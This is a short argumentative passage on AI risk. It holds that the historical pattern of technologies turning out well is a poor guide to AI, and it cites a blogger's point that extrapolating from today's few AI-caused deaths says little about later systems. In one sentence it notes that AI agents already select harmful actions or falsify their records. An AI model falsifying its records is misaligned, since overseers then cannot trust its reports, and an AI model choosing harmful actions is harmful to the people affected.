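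The historical asymmetry is a weak basis for predicting that AI will turn out well. The prediction requires the asymmetry to apply to AI almost as strongly as it did to earlier technologies, but agents that select harmful actions or falsify their records already differ from looms and refrigerants in ways that affect the outcome. Counting the harm AI has done so far would not make the prediction stronger. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from today's systems. People who warn about AI are worried about later systems.
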